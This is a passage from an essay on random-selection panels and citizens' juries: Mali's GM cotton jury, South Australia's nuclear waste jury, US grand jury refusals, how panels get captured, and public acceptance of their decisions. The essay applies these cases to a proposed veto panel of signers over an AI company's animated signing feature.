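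These organizations lost little by refusing to attend because the verdict was only advice, and their absence gave critics something to complain about. A binding veto would give companies more reason to attend, since one that stayed away might lose its product. The rules for such a panel should still specify what happens if an invited party refuses, because a company could otherwise delay or discredit the decision by not turning up. The panel could go ahead and have an independent expert present the absent party's case.

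### How long the block lasted

The jurors delivered their verdict to the Regional Assembly on 29 January 2006. The verdict mattered because Mali had no clear biosafety rules, and Monsanto's regulatory manager for West Africa told Selva that the company could not enter a country without them. The government could therefore keep GM cotton out by not passing a biosafety bill, and it did so for a while.

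How much of the delay the jury caused is disputed. Pimbert calls the delay a direct result of the jury's recommendations. Four jurors defended the recommendations before more than 200 people in the capital, and the National Assembly held a debate on GM crops that June. Some of the best support comes from an opponent, the official who coordinated biosafety at the environment ministry, who complained that everyone was pointing to the Sikasso jury and that things were stalling. Bryant, who visited Mali about five months after the event, made the complaint public in research on the jury's influence. Bryant was a sympathetic evaluator. *Mali's Farmers' Jury* (Bryant 2008), published in a journal from Pimbert's institute, calls the jury a brave attempt to challenge pro-GM thinking.

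The US Embassy in Bamako's *Genetically Modified Organism Law Enacted in Mali* (2008) instead attributes the delay to the country's anti-globalization movement and does not mention the jury. DemocracyNext, which relied partly on interviews with the organizers, says only that the jury "likely contributed". That seems about right, since the jury gave a movement that already opposed GM crops 45 farmers to cite, but nobody can say how long the movement would have delayed the bill without them.

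The law was delayed for less than three years. On 13 November 2008, the National Assembly passed a biosafety law by 108 votes to 20, as Noisette (2008) reported in *MALI*. The environment minister said the law was neither for nor against GM organisms. It allowed them only after strict testing and with the ministry's approval, so it replaced a complete block with case-by-case decisions by officials. The CNOP, the national federation of farmers' organizations, staged a sit-in outside the building during the vote and said nobody had involved farmers' organizations in the process.

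Even then, the law had little effect at first. Noisette's *MALI* (2009) found that nobody could grow GM crops, even experimentally, because the government had not issued the necessary decrees, though the state research institute said it was eager to start. FAO's country profile *Mali* lists a decree on testing GM organisms dated 30 December 2010. A week earlier, the institute's board had authorized research on GM cotton with the state cotton company, according to ISAAA's *Mali IER Board OKs GM Cotton Research* (2011).

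The research seems not to have progressed. Sylla (2020), in *Agricultural Biotechnology Annual*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, knew of no further developments, and Mali had still not approved any GM crop for cultivation or import. Almost 15 years after the verdict, the farmers had the outcome they had asked for. The organizers give much of the credit to farmers' organizations, which kept campaigning against the rules needed to apply the law. But Mali also had a military coup in 2012, and Bt cotton had serious problems in a neighboring country. The jury's verdict was one of several causes, and its influence declined over the years.

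### Whether the farmers were right

Burkina Faso grew Bt cotton from about 2008 to 2016, which gives some idea of what the Malian farmers avoided or missed. Its cotton companies stopped distributing the seed because the fibers were too short to sell for a good price. Several of the Malian jurors had correctly predicted that GM cotton would change in unintended ways, although they had worried more about the safety of the oil than about the fiber.

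Burkina Faso's farmers seem to have liked Bt cotton anyway. *GAIN Reports from December 22, 2025* (2025), a set of summaries from the US Department of Agriculture, states that almost all the country's cotton producers favor its return. The department promotes American farm exports, so its claim should not be treated as conclusive. If the claim is roughly correct, farmers who had grown Bt cotton for years reached the opposite conclusion from farmers who had heard about it for five days.

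Both groups may have judged sensibly. The Malian jurors considered seed prices, friendship between neighbors and dependence on foreign companies, while a grower in Burkina Faso might care mostly about spraying less. But the comparison shows why a block should expire or come up for review. DemocracyNext summarizes the verdict as a rejection of Bt cotton "pending further evidence", whereas one woman on the jury said she never wanted GM crops. No procedure existed for bringing the evidence from Burkina Faso to a second jury. A panel that blocked the animated signer would likewise need a date for new members to review how it had worked elsewhere.

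### Prajateerpu and the complaint from a donor

Pimbert had helped to run a similar jury five years earlier. Prajateerpu, which means "people's verdict", met in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh in June and July 2001. It had about 20 members, most of them poor farmers and many of them women. The organizers sought out people with small plots and little money, whom officials rarely consulted, rather than drawing members by lot from the state's population.

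The jurors watched videos of three possible futures for farming. The first followed Vision 2020, the state government's plan for mechanized farms, GM crops and far fewer people working the land. The second relied on organic exports, and the third on local self-reliance. Jurors could combine parts of these futures or add their own ideas. After questioning witnesses, including one from Syngenta, they rejected GM crops and the plan to move people off the land. They asked for local control over seed, land and food.

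The verdict embarrassed Britain's Department for International Development, which was giving the state government a great deal of aid. Its office in India complained to the two British institutes behind the report that the jury was unrepresentative and the evidence unbalanced. The organizers replied that they had given poor farmers most of the seats on purpose, because the plan would affect them most and they had had little say in it. They also pointed to their oversight panel, chaired by a retired judge of India's Supreme Court.

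This dispute combined two decisions that a group panel has to keep separate: who counts as the affected group, and which of its members get seats. The organizers had a good case for choosing poor farmers as the group. The department's complaint had more force against the choice of individual farmers, since organizers can pick agreeable people even without meaning to. A lottery among the state's small farmers would have kept the same affected group and removed most of the suspicion about how its members were chosen.

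The Indian and Malian juries that rejected GM crops shared an organizer and a general approach, so their agreement is not independent evidence of a pattern. The Indian jury may also have weakened the Malian one. The organizers suspect that bad publicity from Prajateerpu, the Indian jury, led the Syngenta Foundation to refuse to come to Sikasso.

### Patients and social media users

At least one panel of this kind has said yes. In July 2022, 15 people in Uganda spent two days deciding whether researchers should be able to use electronic medical records. They included people living with HIV, patient representatives, students and staff of health facilities. DemocracyNext reports that they unanimously agreed to the use of anonymized records, with safeguards. They had been asked whether the data should be used "and if so, under what conditions", so they could approve its use with limits. The Malian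 jury could also set conditions, and DemocracyNext lists stronger biosafety rules and labeling among the jury's recommendations, but the jury still rejected GM cotton.

The Ugandan members seem to have been chosen for their connection with health care rather than by lot. DemocracyNext found that organizers of most such panels in Africa choose some or all members deliberately, largely because they lack good population data. Health facility staff also have different interests from patients. Including both makes the panel better informed, but it leaves patients without a veto of their own.

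A deliberative poll about virtual reality came closer to a real draw from a restricted group. Stanford University ran it in December 2022 for Meta, the owner of Facebook, with 786 people from Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. The recruiters took a random sample of addresses and looked for active social media users there. Screening this way would be very expensive for signers, but it is manageable when a large share of households qualify. Participants discussed proposals online for more than 12 hours and rated them before and after. They did not issue a verdict, and Meta was free to ignore the ratings.

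### Where the lot is the group's own custom

Outsiders or officials introduced the selection method in all of these cases, but Munda villagers in the Indian state of Jharkhand have long chosen leaders by chance. *What if we selected our leaders by lottery?* (Shah, 2021), an anthropologist's study of Indigenous communities in eastern India, compares their rotating, randomly chosen leaders with the Indian state's elected politicians and the Maoist revolutionaries active in the same hills. Critics have faulted these communities for failing to produce leaders. Shah answers that their ideal is instead a society in which anyone may become a leader.

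The custom bears on Lafont's objection that nobody authorizes a random panel. If a community has long accepted that chance decides who leads, its members have authorized the method about as clearly as voters authorize an election. A company that invented a lottery for signers could not claim that authorization, though it could let signers help design the lottery, as farmers' organizations helped design the Sikasso jury.

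This custom offers little evidence of how well a group panel would reason, because these villagers choose leaders who serve for a period, while a panel judges one proposal after hearing evidence about it. Customary assemblies can also be unfair. DemocracyNext warns that political elites can capture them, and elders usually moderate the palaver. In the jury's version, the organizers gave that role to trained facilitators.

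### A jury among leaders and organizations

The jury at Sikasso nearly failed to open because of opposition from its apparent allies. Two days before the hearings, well-known anti-globalization campaigners and peasant leaders, who were in the capital for another meeting, became convinced that Syngenta controlled the event. They urged civil society witnesses to boycott it and planned to denounce it at the opening press conference. Other leaders from La Via Campesina, an international peasant movement, talked them out of it a few hours before the start.

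Some of the peasant leaders later admitted they had also feared that ordinary farmers would not understand the issue and would come out in favor of GM cotton. A random panel has most to offer when its members may want something their leaders do not, but that is also when leaders have most reason to undermine it. The Sikasso case does not show what would have happened if the jurors had favored GM cotton, because they agreed with the campaigners. A harder test would be a verdict that the group's organizations hated, such as a panel of signers approving the animated signer after every Deaf association had condemned it.

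The jury dissolved after five days, and nobody had set up a system to track what became of its recommendations, but the farmers' organizations could still act after the verdict. In 2008 the CNOP sat outside the National Assembly, and it then planned to go from village to village telling farmers that their representatives had ignored them. The organizers also believe that the regional government left the proceedings alone partly because powerful producers' organizations sat on the steering committee. Signers without strong associations would have to get such protection elsewhere, perhaps from a regulator or a contract that they could enforce in court.

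The 2008 law gave organizations a lasting role. Sylla describes a national biosafety committee that includes farmers' associations, officials, scientists, journalists and members of the public. It advises the environment minister, who makes the decision. The procedure does not include a randomly chosen jury, although further juries on farming and food met in Mali in 2010.

How the government got its bill passed shows most clearly how a leader differs from a panel. The US Embassy reports that officials won over Aminata Dramane Traoré, a former culture minister and the country's leading anti-globalization campaigner, by giving her a seat on a committee that examined the issue. The embassy concluded that this had dealt with the opponents' fears. Unlike the jury, Traoré could negotiate, and the strict testing rules may have been partly her achievement. But her agreement did not settle the matter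 for the farmers, whose federation was protesting outside on the day of the vote. Under a binding veto, the government could still have bargained with her, but it would then have had to put the revised bill to a new jury of farmers.

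## Random panels that stopped a decision, and who steered them

Most of the companies and agencies with a stake in Mali's cotton stayed away from the Sikasso hearings, but panels drawn from whole populations have faced parties that turned up and pressed for a particular answer. Two especially useful cases are a South Australian jury that helped end a plan to import nuclear waste, and American grand juries, which can legally refuse to let a prosecution go ahead.

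### A jury on nuclear waste

In March 2015, South Australia's government set up a royal commission, a formal public inquiry, into expanding the state's nuclear industry. In May 2016 the commission recommended that the state earn money by storing and disposing of other countries' used nuclear fuel. Nuclear activity was already a painful subject in the state. According to an article on citizens' assemblies in LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, nuclear weapons tests in the 1950s and 1960s contaminated Maralinga and Emu Field, home to several Aboriginal peoples, and nobody can live there today.

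The premier, Jay Weatherill, wanted ordinary people to help decide. The newDemocracy Foundation, a non-profit that designs mini-publics, started with a jury of about 50 people, who picked out the issues the whole state needed to discuss. Officials then held drop-in sessions around the state and visited 31 Aboriginal communities, according to Weatherill's statement in the Parliament of South Australia's *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Royal Commission* (2016). A much larger jury then considered under what circumstances, if any, the state could take the waste. newDemocracy's project page, *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Engagement*, calls the result a "gateway decision" on whether the state had broad social consent to continue.

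News reports usually gave this jury 350 members, but Carson (2017), the foundation's research director, counted 328 in *Learnings from South Australia's Nuclear Fuel Cycle Jury*, a frank review of what went wrong. The jury met for six days over three weekends in October and November 2016 and heard more than 100 witnesses. Two thirds of the jurors opposed taking the waste "under any circumstances", while the other third would have pursued it on certain conditions. World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal* lists three reasons for the refusal: the jurors had too little information to say yes, Aboriginal people had not consented, and the economic case was unconvincing.

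### Why the jury disagreed with the polls

The government also surveyed about 4,000 people. Weatherill reported that 43% supported pursuing a waste facility and 37% opposed it, so about 46% of those with an opinion were opposed. If the organizers had drawn 328 people at random from that group and nobody had changed sides, the chance of a two-thirds majority against the plan would have been less than one in a billion. Even if every undecided person had turned against the plan, opposition would have reached only 57%.

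The jury's minority blamed the verdict on recruitment, saying in its report that the organizers had announced the question before asking for volunteers, which could have drawn in opponents. If nobody changed their mind, opponents would have had to volunteer at a little over twice the rate of supporters to produce the verdict, which is plausible for such a divisive subject.

Carson at least partly disagrees. She reports that about 5% of the jurors held strong views, roughly the share one would expect in the wider community. That is about 16 people, far fewer than the 219 who formed the majority. But mild opponents may also have volunteered more readily than mild supporters, and a count of strong views would not show this. Carson also calls the recruitment of activists "perhaps-inevitable" on such a subject.

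The jurors may also have learned something from their six days of evidence and discussion, after which the majority were unconvinced by the economic case. The survey respondents heard no witnesses. The two groups also answered different questions, and someone can favor investigating a waste facility but reject the plan on offer. Secret ballots before and after the hearings would help separate the effect of what jurors hear from the effect of who volunteers.

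### What went wrong at the hearings

The government's campaign seems to have hurt its case. The foundation had advised officials to ask open questions and avoid selling an outcome, but much of the material they distributed was one-sided. Many jurors arrived feeling that the government was pushing something onto them, and some showed facilitators the leaflets as proof that it had already decided. On the first day, speakers defended the commission's procedures instead of describing the stadium-sized concrete bunker that the state would build several hundred meters underground.

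Opponents applied pressure inside the jury. Some jurors put red dots on their name tags to show that they would vote no, and Carson recorded about 30 comments from people who felt intimidated. InDaily's *REVEALED* (2016) reports that the official board overseeing the consultation also heard that some jurors had pressured others while the minority report was being written. Members of the majority heckled the minority when it presented its report.

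The jurors also did not all hear the same evidence. In *Facts alone do not convince South Australians*, Hore-Lacy describes testifying at one of five expert panels, of which each juror could attend three. He estimates that 200 to 220 people heard his panel on safety, so about a third of the jury did not. He complains that the economics panel was full of skeptics, because jurors could choose whom to hear and many already leaned one way. Hore-Lacy worked for the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, so his account is partisan, but the oversight board also noted public criticism of how the economic witnesses were selected.

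Letting jurors choose witnesses is meant to stop organizers from steering the panel. Iain Walker, who runs the foundation, told LSJ that it gives people control over the content and its sources. But if self-selection has skewed the panel, its members may invite witnesses who skew it further. A panel of signers could avoid this by giving supporters and opponents equal time and letting members choose only some additional witnesses.

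Carson now thinks the foundation should have run seven local juries of 40 to 50 people for three or four days before bringing them together. People in smaller groups have more reason to read the material, and a faction in one town could not have intimidated jurors in another.

### Aboriginal consent and the promised veto

Carson believes that only four of the 328 jurors were Indigenous, though the organizers had no way to check people's answers. Aboriginal people made up about 2% of the state's population, so a proportional share would have been six or seven jurors. A fair draw would produce four or fewer about one time in five. Whether or not the shortfall was due to chance, nearly all the jurors had to rely on witnesses to learn what Aboriginal people wanted.

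Several Aboriginal women spoke to the whole jury, while each expert panel reached only part of it. In the Parliament of South Australia's *Nuclear Waste* (2016), Weatherill said Aboriginal people had called on the jurors to stand up for them and protect their land. He had been told that this powerfully influenced the jury, and he thought many Aboriginal people were pleasantly surprised. The jury was about 99% non-Indigenous but treated the lack of Aboriginal consent as a reason to refuse, which counts against the assumption that only members of a minority will protect it.

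But the jurors relied on the people who came to speak, and those people may not have represented everyone. Weatherill told Parliament about a delegation that had asked him to end the fight for good. One member said he or she would discuss a facility if it offered real benefits, which alarmed the environmental groups that had brought the delegation. Weatherill concluded that Aboriginal communities had no single voice, and that some people kept quiet for fear of criticism. He had wanted to keep the plan alive, so he had a motive to stress division. Still, if campaigners help choose a group's spokespeople, a panel that defers to those spokespeople is partly deferring to the campaigners.

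A random panel of Aboriginal people could have tested whether the speakers' views were widely shared, but it might have been the wrong body to decide. In many Aboriginal communities, certain people have the right to speak for a particular area of land, which is called speaking for country, and a lottery would ignore that right. Weatherill pointed instead to the existing process for negotiating land use agreements, which had identified such people. The case for random selection is stronger for a group like signers, which has no comparable custom.

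On 15 November 2016, nine days after receiving the verdict, Weatherill told Parliament that only a referendum could establish public consent. If the opposition supported the plan again and voters approved it, he said, the government would give a local Aboriginal community "a final right of veto" over any facility on its land. The leader of the opposition asked whether this meant the referendum would not bind the premier. Weatherill answered that he wanted Aboriginal people to have "the surety that it would never happen without their consent".

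This promise came close to the kind of veto a group panel might hold, but Weatherill did not say who would exercise it for the community, or whether people living along the transport route would have a say. A small community would also have had to refuse a project that a majority of the state had just approved, while the government waited for the income. Asking the community first would have avoided that pressure.

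Nobody ever used the veto. In June 2017, Weatherill ruled out a referendum even if his party won the next election (The New Daily, *Weatherill rejects SA nuclear-waste dump plan once and for all*, 2017). The jury's influence on this is hard to judge. The opposition had withdrawn its support within days of the verdict, which might have ended the plan anyway, although the verdict may also have made withdrawing easier. Weatherill still said he did not regret using a jury. He told Richardson (2017), in *There’s no foreseeable opportunity for this*, that it had revealed the wider community's solidarity with Aboriginal people, who would first have to be comfortable with any such proposal.

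### The grand jury's rarely used veto

Unlike the South Australian jury, which could only advise, American federal grand juries have a binding power to refuse. Prosecutors generally need a grand jury's approval, called an indictment, before they can put someone on trial for a serious federal crime. A court summons citizens at random, and between 16 and 23 of them sit at a time. At least 12 must agree to indict, so if only 16 attend, five can block the charge by withholding their votes.

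On paper this is a strong veto, but for years grand juries almost never used it. In 2010, prosecutors pursued about 162,000 federal cases, and grand juries refused to indict in 11, according to the ABA Journal's *Grand juries almost always indict, federal stats show*. The true refusal rate was somewhat higher than the one in 14,700 these figures imply, because not every case went to a grand jury. The Hill's *Not all grand juries are created equal* notes that the figures do not show how many indictments prosecutors sought, but it still considers the grand jury "largely a secret rubber stamp".

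The usual explanation is that prosecutors control what the jurors hear. Talk of the Sound's *Grand Juries Almost Never Say No* (2026) explains that prosecutors present evidence in secret, with no defense lawyer in the room, and need only show probable cause that someone committed a crime. The Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that federal prosecutors do not have to show a grand jury evidence that favors the suspect. Jurors may also sit for months and hear many cases from the same office, which gives them time to start trusting it.

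A veto that is rarely used may still deter bad proposals, however. Prosecutors who know they will face a grand jury may drop their weakest cases beforehand, and an AI company might likewise abandon its worst ideas before a panel saw them. A low refusal rate could also mean that members are too poorly informed to use the veto, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Prosecutors may also be able to get a grand jury to refuse to indict when they want it to. Grand juries seem to refuse more often when the suspect is a police officer. Jurors may trust the police, or prosecutors, who work with the police every day, may present such cases halfheartedly. A refusal then lets the prosecutor blame the jury. Similarly, an AI company that no longer wanted to pay for a feature could present it badly and let the panel take the blame for stopping it.

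### Refusals in 2025 and 2026

Grand juries have recently become much more willing to refuse to indict. In 2025, one in Washington, D.C., would not indict a man who had thrown a sandwich at a federal officer (Techdirt, *Federal Grand Jury Refuses To Indict DC Sandwich Thrower*, 2025). Three grand juries there rejected a charge that Sidney Reid had assaulted an FBI agent. In December 2025, two grand juries in Virginia refused to indict New York's attorney general, Letitia James, after a judge threw out an earlier indictment.

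The refusals continued in 2026. In late October, a Washington grand jury refused to indict Cassidy Hutchinson, a former White House aide, over her testimony about the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol, according to Raw Story's *DOJ suffers humiliating defeat as grand jury rejects bid* (2026). On 30 October, jurors there also rejected a case against someone accused of voting in two places, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ humiliated as grand jury rejects another indictment* (2026).

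These cases total eight refusals involving five people, compared with 11 refusals nationwide in 2010. The full number must be higher, because these are only well-known cases and the federal government has published no comparable annual count since 2010.

Prosecutors still control the hearing, so the cases, and jurors' trust in the people who bring them, have probably changed. Reason's *The failed indictment of Cassidy Hutchinson reflects grand jury resistance* (2026) attributes the refusals to politically motivated charges. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor and former federal prosecutor, said the three refusals to indict Reid reflected the evidence more than anything else, according to the Star-Telegram. Schulkin, Goodman and Khan's *Judges and Grand Juries Reject Trump's Efforts to Investigate* (2026) documents that judges have also been rejecting the administration's subpoenas and search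 warrants. That makes it less likely that the jurors were simply careless or confused.

Partisanship may still have played a part. About 90% of Washington's voters chose Donald Trump's opponent in 2024, so even a fair draw there produces a jury likely to distrust his prosecutors. Grand juries give no reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether the jurors decided as they did because the evidence was weak or because they disliked the president. A panel of signers that published its reasons would be easier to judge.

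Jurors may also find it easier to refuse when they know something the prosecutor did not tell them. A video of the sandwich incident had spread widely online before the jurors met. Panel members who had already used an animated signer at a train station or clinic would have a similar advantage over those who had seen only the company's demonstration.

Reid's case also shows how a party can work around a veto. Prosecutors can try another grand jury after one refuses to indict, and they tried three times. They then charged her with a misdemeanor, a lesser crime that needs no indictment, and did the same to the man who threw the sandwich. Trial juries acquitted both. A company barred from resubmitting the same feature could likewise relabel it as a small update that falls outside the panel's authority, so the panel's rules would have to cover relabeling too.

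### How interest groups and organizers influence panels

Some interest groups withdraw from a panel instead of trying to win it over. In *When the Forum Meets Interest Politics* (2006), a study of mini-publics in Australia and Germany, Carolyn Hendriks found that interest groups often took part when they expected a strategic benefit, such as publicity for their cause or public trust in a product. They had little reason to cooperate when they thought they could do better elsewhere. In one Australian case, drinks and packaging companies pulled out of a citizens' jury on refundable bottle deposits.

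These findings fit what happened at Sikasso. A binding veto might bring such parties to the hearings, but it would also give them more reason to attack the panel. Before the panel met, a company that expected to lose might argue publicly that it was biased.

Clients are another source of pressure. Emma Fletcher and Emily Jenke founded DemocracyCo, the firm that ran the South Australian jury, which newDemocracy designed. When LSJ asked how often political interests try to meddle with the agenda, Fletcher answered, "Constantly." Jenke added that every client has an agenda, which her firm asks them to set aside. Both have a commercial interest in appearing to resist such pressure, but they gain nothing by exaggerating how common it is.

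Fletcher also believes the nuclear jury was asked the wrong question. She would have asked what economic future was best for the state, so that jurors could compare waste storage with other ways to create jobs. A panel that can only block something faces the same kind of narrow question. It could at least ask what the company would do if the panel refused. Signers might judge the animated signer differently if the alternative was more interpreters rather than no service at all.

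Organizers have the most influence when members must write something. The French citizens' convention on climate asked 150 people to draft measures to cut emissions. Working partly in smaller groups, they produced 149 proposals over 16 days, and few got less than 70% support. Thierry Pech, who ran a center-left think tank, and Laurence Tubiana, who had helped negotiate the Paris climate agreement, chaired the committee that governed the convention. Experts and lawyers helped the members turn ideas into policy.

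Louis-Gaëtan Giraudet and colleagues observed the convention and asked whether this help had taken the decisions away from the members. In *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy* (2022), they conclude that the organizers contributed significantly but did not impair the members' creativity or freedom of choice. This is reassuring but not conclusive. Observers can see an expert rewrite a proposal, but they can't easily see which proposals members missed because nobody mentioned them. A fairer test would give two panels the same task under different organizers and compare the results.

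The French evidence matters most for a panel that may attach conditions, since one that can only block has no measures to draft.

### Six routes of capture

These cases and the organizers' own experience suggest at least one safeguard against each way an interested party could capture a panel.

| Route | Evidence | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | DemocracyCo's founders say clients constantly try to shape it | A neutral body sets the question, and members can ask to change it |
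| Witnesses | Prosecutors alone decide what grand juries hear | Equal time for each side, plus some witnesses chosen by the members |
| Facilitation | Organizers contributed significantly to the French convention's proposals | Facilitators hired by a neutral body, moved between tables and recorded |
| Recruitment | South Australia's minority report said announcing the question drew in opponents | An invitation that does not reveal the exact question |
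| Payment | Without pay, "you only get retirees and rich people", says recruiter Sonia Randhawa | The same fee for everyone, from a fund that no interested party controls |
| Pressure on named members | About 30 comments in South Australia concerned intimidation | Names withheld until after the verdict, a secret ballot, and no campaign badges |

The recruitment safeguard has a drawback. Organizers could send letters inviting signers to help decide "a question about services for Deaf people" and reveal the details only after they had volunteered. Some would then withdraw, perhaps because they did not care about AI, and the remaining pool could be as lopsided as before. But organizers could ask for volunteers' opinions before revealing the question and see whether one side was leaving faster. Courts avoid much of the problem by making jury service compulsory. A private company cannot compel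 anyone to serve, and a government might hesitate to fine signers for refusing to join a panel about a chatbot.

Payment affects the panel's reputation as well as its membership. Jurors in South Australia heard a rumor that newDemocracy's founder, whose family foundation pays for its work, had energy interests that would benefit from a yes vote. Carson says the rumor was false. A family company had once invested in solar power, which would have given the founder a reason to prefer a no vote, but it sold that investment in 2014. The organizers said nothing because they worried that correcting the rumor would look like interference, and Carson remains unsure whether that was right. Publishing the organizer's funding and investments before the first session would have made it easier to decide whether to respond.

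Secrecy is the hardest safeguard to provide for a small group. newDemocracy's *What is a Citizens' Jury?* states that the foundation gives governments no information about jurors, but journalists filmed the first nuclear jury when it met in Adelaide, so its members were not anonymous. A panel of signers could keep cameras out, but a member who disappears from the Deaf club for four days might still be easy to identify, and secret ballots would then matter more.

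Grand jury secrecy protects jurors and suspects, but it can also protect a prosecutor who leaves out important evidence, because outsiders can't see the omission. A panel reviewing AI behavior can keep its members' names and votes secret while publishing the evidence, the witness list and the company's presentation. If some technical details have to stay confidential, an independent expert could check what the company withheld.

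### Capturing leaders and associations instead

An interested party has to influence many people to capture a panel, but perhaps only one to capture a leader. Someone would have had to change about 56 votes in six days to turn the South Australian verdict into a majority for the plan. A company that wants a leader's consent can take years and offer research funding, a job after retirement or a seat on an advisory board. Mali's government similarly won over the country's leading GM critic with a committee seat.

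Advocacy groups are especially open to influence from their funders. McCoy and colleagues examined 104 of the largest American patient organizations in *Conflicts of Interest for Patient-Advocacy Organizations* (2017). At least 83% received money from drug, medical device or biotechnology companies, and at least 39% had a current or former industry executive on their board. Accepting money does not prove that a group changed its position, but it gives the companies leverage because they can withdraw the funding.

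Elections and membership votes offer some protection, but members cannot always detect capture. In *Chiefs* (2014), Acemoglu, Reed and Robinson found that economic development was worse in parts of Sierra Leone where fewer families could compete for the chieftaincy, yet people there reported more respect for the chief's authority. The researchers suspect that powerful chiefs had gained control of local civic organizations. If so, a group's apparent satisfaction with its leaders may partly reflect the leaders' power over it.

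A leader holding a veto should disclose gifts and meetings, serve a limited term and be barred from later working for the company. An association should publish its donors and perhaps refuse money from any company it judges. These rules are simpler to write than the rules for a panel, but someone has to enforce them for years, while a panel needs close supervision for only a few months.

Panel members can also have ambitions. Thirteen members of the French convention, about one in 11, later started political careers. That may be good for democracy, but some members may have been thinking about voters, parties or future employers while they served.

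Random selection also makes the organizer a new target for influence. Members leave after a few days, but the organizer stays, builds relationships with clients and may want the next contract. By the time of LSJ's article, newDemocracy had run about 40 panels since 2004. An organizer that depends on repeat business has much the same problem as an association that depends on grants. If the company chose and paid the organizer of every panel on AI signing, it could influence the agenda, the witnesses and the facilitators without approaching any signer.

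A regulator could reduce this risk by charging the company a fee and assigning an organizer from an approved list, perhaps also by lot. The company and the main Deaf associations could each object to a limited number of names. If no regulator was willing, the company and the associations could set up the same arrangement by contract, before anyone knew which feature the first panel would judge.

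## Surveys and votes on whether people accept a random panel's decision

People may reject a random panel's decision even if the draw was fair and the organizer was honest. Surveys and votes show whether people accept such decisions, whereas Lafont's argument about deference concerns whether they should. Most of the surveys are about panels that are drawn from a whole population and advise or replace politicians. None covers a panel from one group that can block a company's product, so the surveys are only indirect evidence of how people would react to a panel of signers.

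### Advice and binding decisions

In March 2020, Pilet, Bol and colleagues surveyed 15,406 adults in 15 Western European countries for *Public support for deliberative citizens' assemblies selected through sortition* (2023). Respondents rated the idea of having citizens chosen by lot deliberate for several days and then make policy decisions instead of politicians. On a scale from 0 (a very bad idea) to 10 (a very good one), the average answer was 4.32. About 18% answered 0, and only 6% answered 10. Support was hardly any higher in countries that had held more assemblies.

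Pilet and colleagues asked about panels that make decisions because they feared that even people who disliked panels would approve of an advisory one as harmless. That makes their survey more relevant to a veto than most, although the power to replace politicians is far greater than the power to stop one animated signer.

Advisory panels scored higher. In Northern Ireland in 2019, 1,018 people rated the idea of an advisory citizens' assembly 6.7 out of 10 on average. The gap of more than two points is only suggestive, since the places and questions differed.

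Americans are also wary of letting panels make decisions. Már and Gastil (2021) surveyed 1,561 people in Oregon, Massachusetts and California shortly before the 2018 elections for *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?* A quarter trusted a mini-public to "make decisions on behalf of the wider public", 39% did not, and the rest were unsure. With so many people undecided, a well-run panel or a scandal might shift opinion.

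In a German experiment, Goldberg and Bächtiger (2022, *Catching the ‘Deliberative Wave’?*) showed 2,039 people a short video about citizen forums and some arguments for and against their main features. Each person then picked the better forum in each of six invented pairs. The forums varied randomly and independently in nine ways, including their size, their topic and whether their decision was binding, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each feature separately.

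People were about 2.5 percentage points less likely to choose a forum if its decision was binding than if it only made a recommendation. They preferred large forums to small ones, and majorities of 71% to majorities of 52%. They also liked forums that included politicians. A panel of 25 signers that blocks a feature by 13 votes to 12 would have almost all the traits these respondents disliked. But the 2.5-point drop for binding decisions is small, which suggests only mild reluctance.

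The same pattern appears outside Germany. For *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal?*, Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger (2024) ran one experiment in the United States, Ireland and Finland in 2022. They chose countries that differ widely in political trust and in experience with mini-publics, but the results were almost identical. People found mini-publics moderately attractive but were very reluctant to give them binding power. Past participants, who made up less than 5% of the sample, were more open to binding power but not clearly in favor of it.

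People who distrust those in charge also tend to be more open to random panels. In the survey by Pilet and colleagues, support was 0.66 points lower for each extra point of confidence in political elites on a four-point scale. Among dissatisfied Germans, binding power made little difference. If the same holds for companies, signers who distrust the maker of the animated signer may welcome a binding panel more than these averages suggest.

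### When people's own side loses

People rarely object to a procedure that gives them what they want, so acceptance is best measured among those who lose. *Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) did this with 1,309 Irish adults. Respondents said whether Ireland should pay every adult a basic income of €200 a week, then read an invented account of how the country had decided against their view. Either parliament or a referendum made the decision, depending on the version. Some versions also included an advisory citizens' assembly, which had either agreed or disagreed with the respondent.

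The table gives average scores out of 10 for how fair people found the process and how willing they were to accept the decision. The averages were calculated from the published regression results.

| How the respondent's side lost | Fairness | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament decided without a panel | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Parliament overruled a panel that had agreed with the respondent | 5.0 | 5.6 |
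| Parliament followed a panel that had disagreed with the respondent | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| A referendum decided without a panel | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| A referendum overruled a panel that had agreed with the respondent | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| A referendum confirmed a panel that had disagreed with the respondent | 6.9 | 7.1 |

The third row comes closest to a veto. A panel had ruled against these people, and they still found the process fairer than people who had lost in parliament alone did. It also resembles a veto because 71% of respondents favored the basic income, so most of them read about the rejection of something they wanted. But parliament still made the final decision, and the experiment included no version in which the panel decided alone.

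Panels made people with little trust in politicians more willing to accept the decision, but made no difference among those with high trust. A referendum raised acceptance more than a panel did. The nearest equivalent to a referendum here would be a vote of all signers, where practical.

Another weakness of the experiment is that people tend to skim invented scenarios, and 40% of respondents could not correctly recall the final decision afterward. The results were similar among respondents who remembered everything, but a signer who loses access to a hospital service would pay far more attention than someone filling in a questionnaire.

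In *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, Van Dijk and Lefevere report on a Belgian experiment with 3,102 people, in which political support was lower when a government rejected a panel's advice than when it had never asked a panel. In Ireland, Germann and colleagues found that overruling the panel removed most of its benefit but did no further harm.

People hesitate to give panels binding power, but they also dislike it when authorities overrule a panel. Goldberg and colleagues suspect the second finding partly reflects a "knee-jerk" preference for following advice once someone mentions it. The two views are also consistent if people want authorities to follow a panel nearly always but to be able to overrule it in cases of serious mistakes. A company that set up an advisory panel of signers and then launched the feature against its advice might be less trusted than one that had never asked.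 Giving the panel a true veto avoids that outcome, but the company can then no longer overrule serious mistakes.

People's support for a panel seems to depend more on what it decides than on how much power it has. In the German experiment, a forum was about 6.5 percentage points more likely to win support if its conclusion matched the respondent's opinion, more than twice the effect of giving it binding power. To test for the same pattern, Pilet and colleagues told half their respondents what share of the country agreed with them on Europe, immigration and social benefits. People who learned that many others shared their view became somewhat more willing to let a random panel decide, presumably because they expected it to decide their way.

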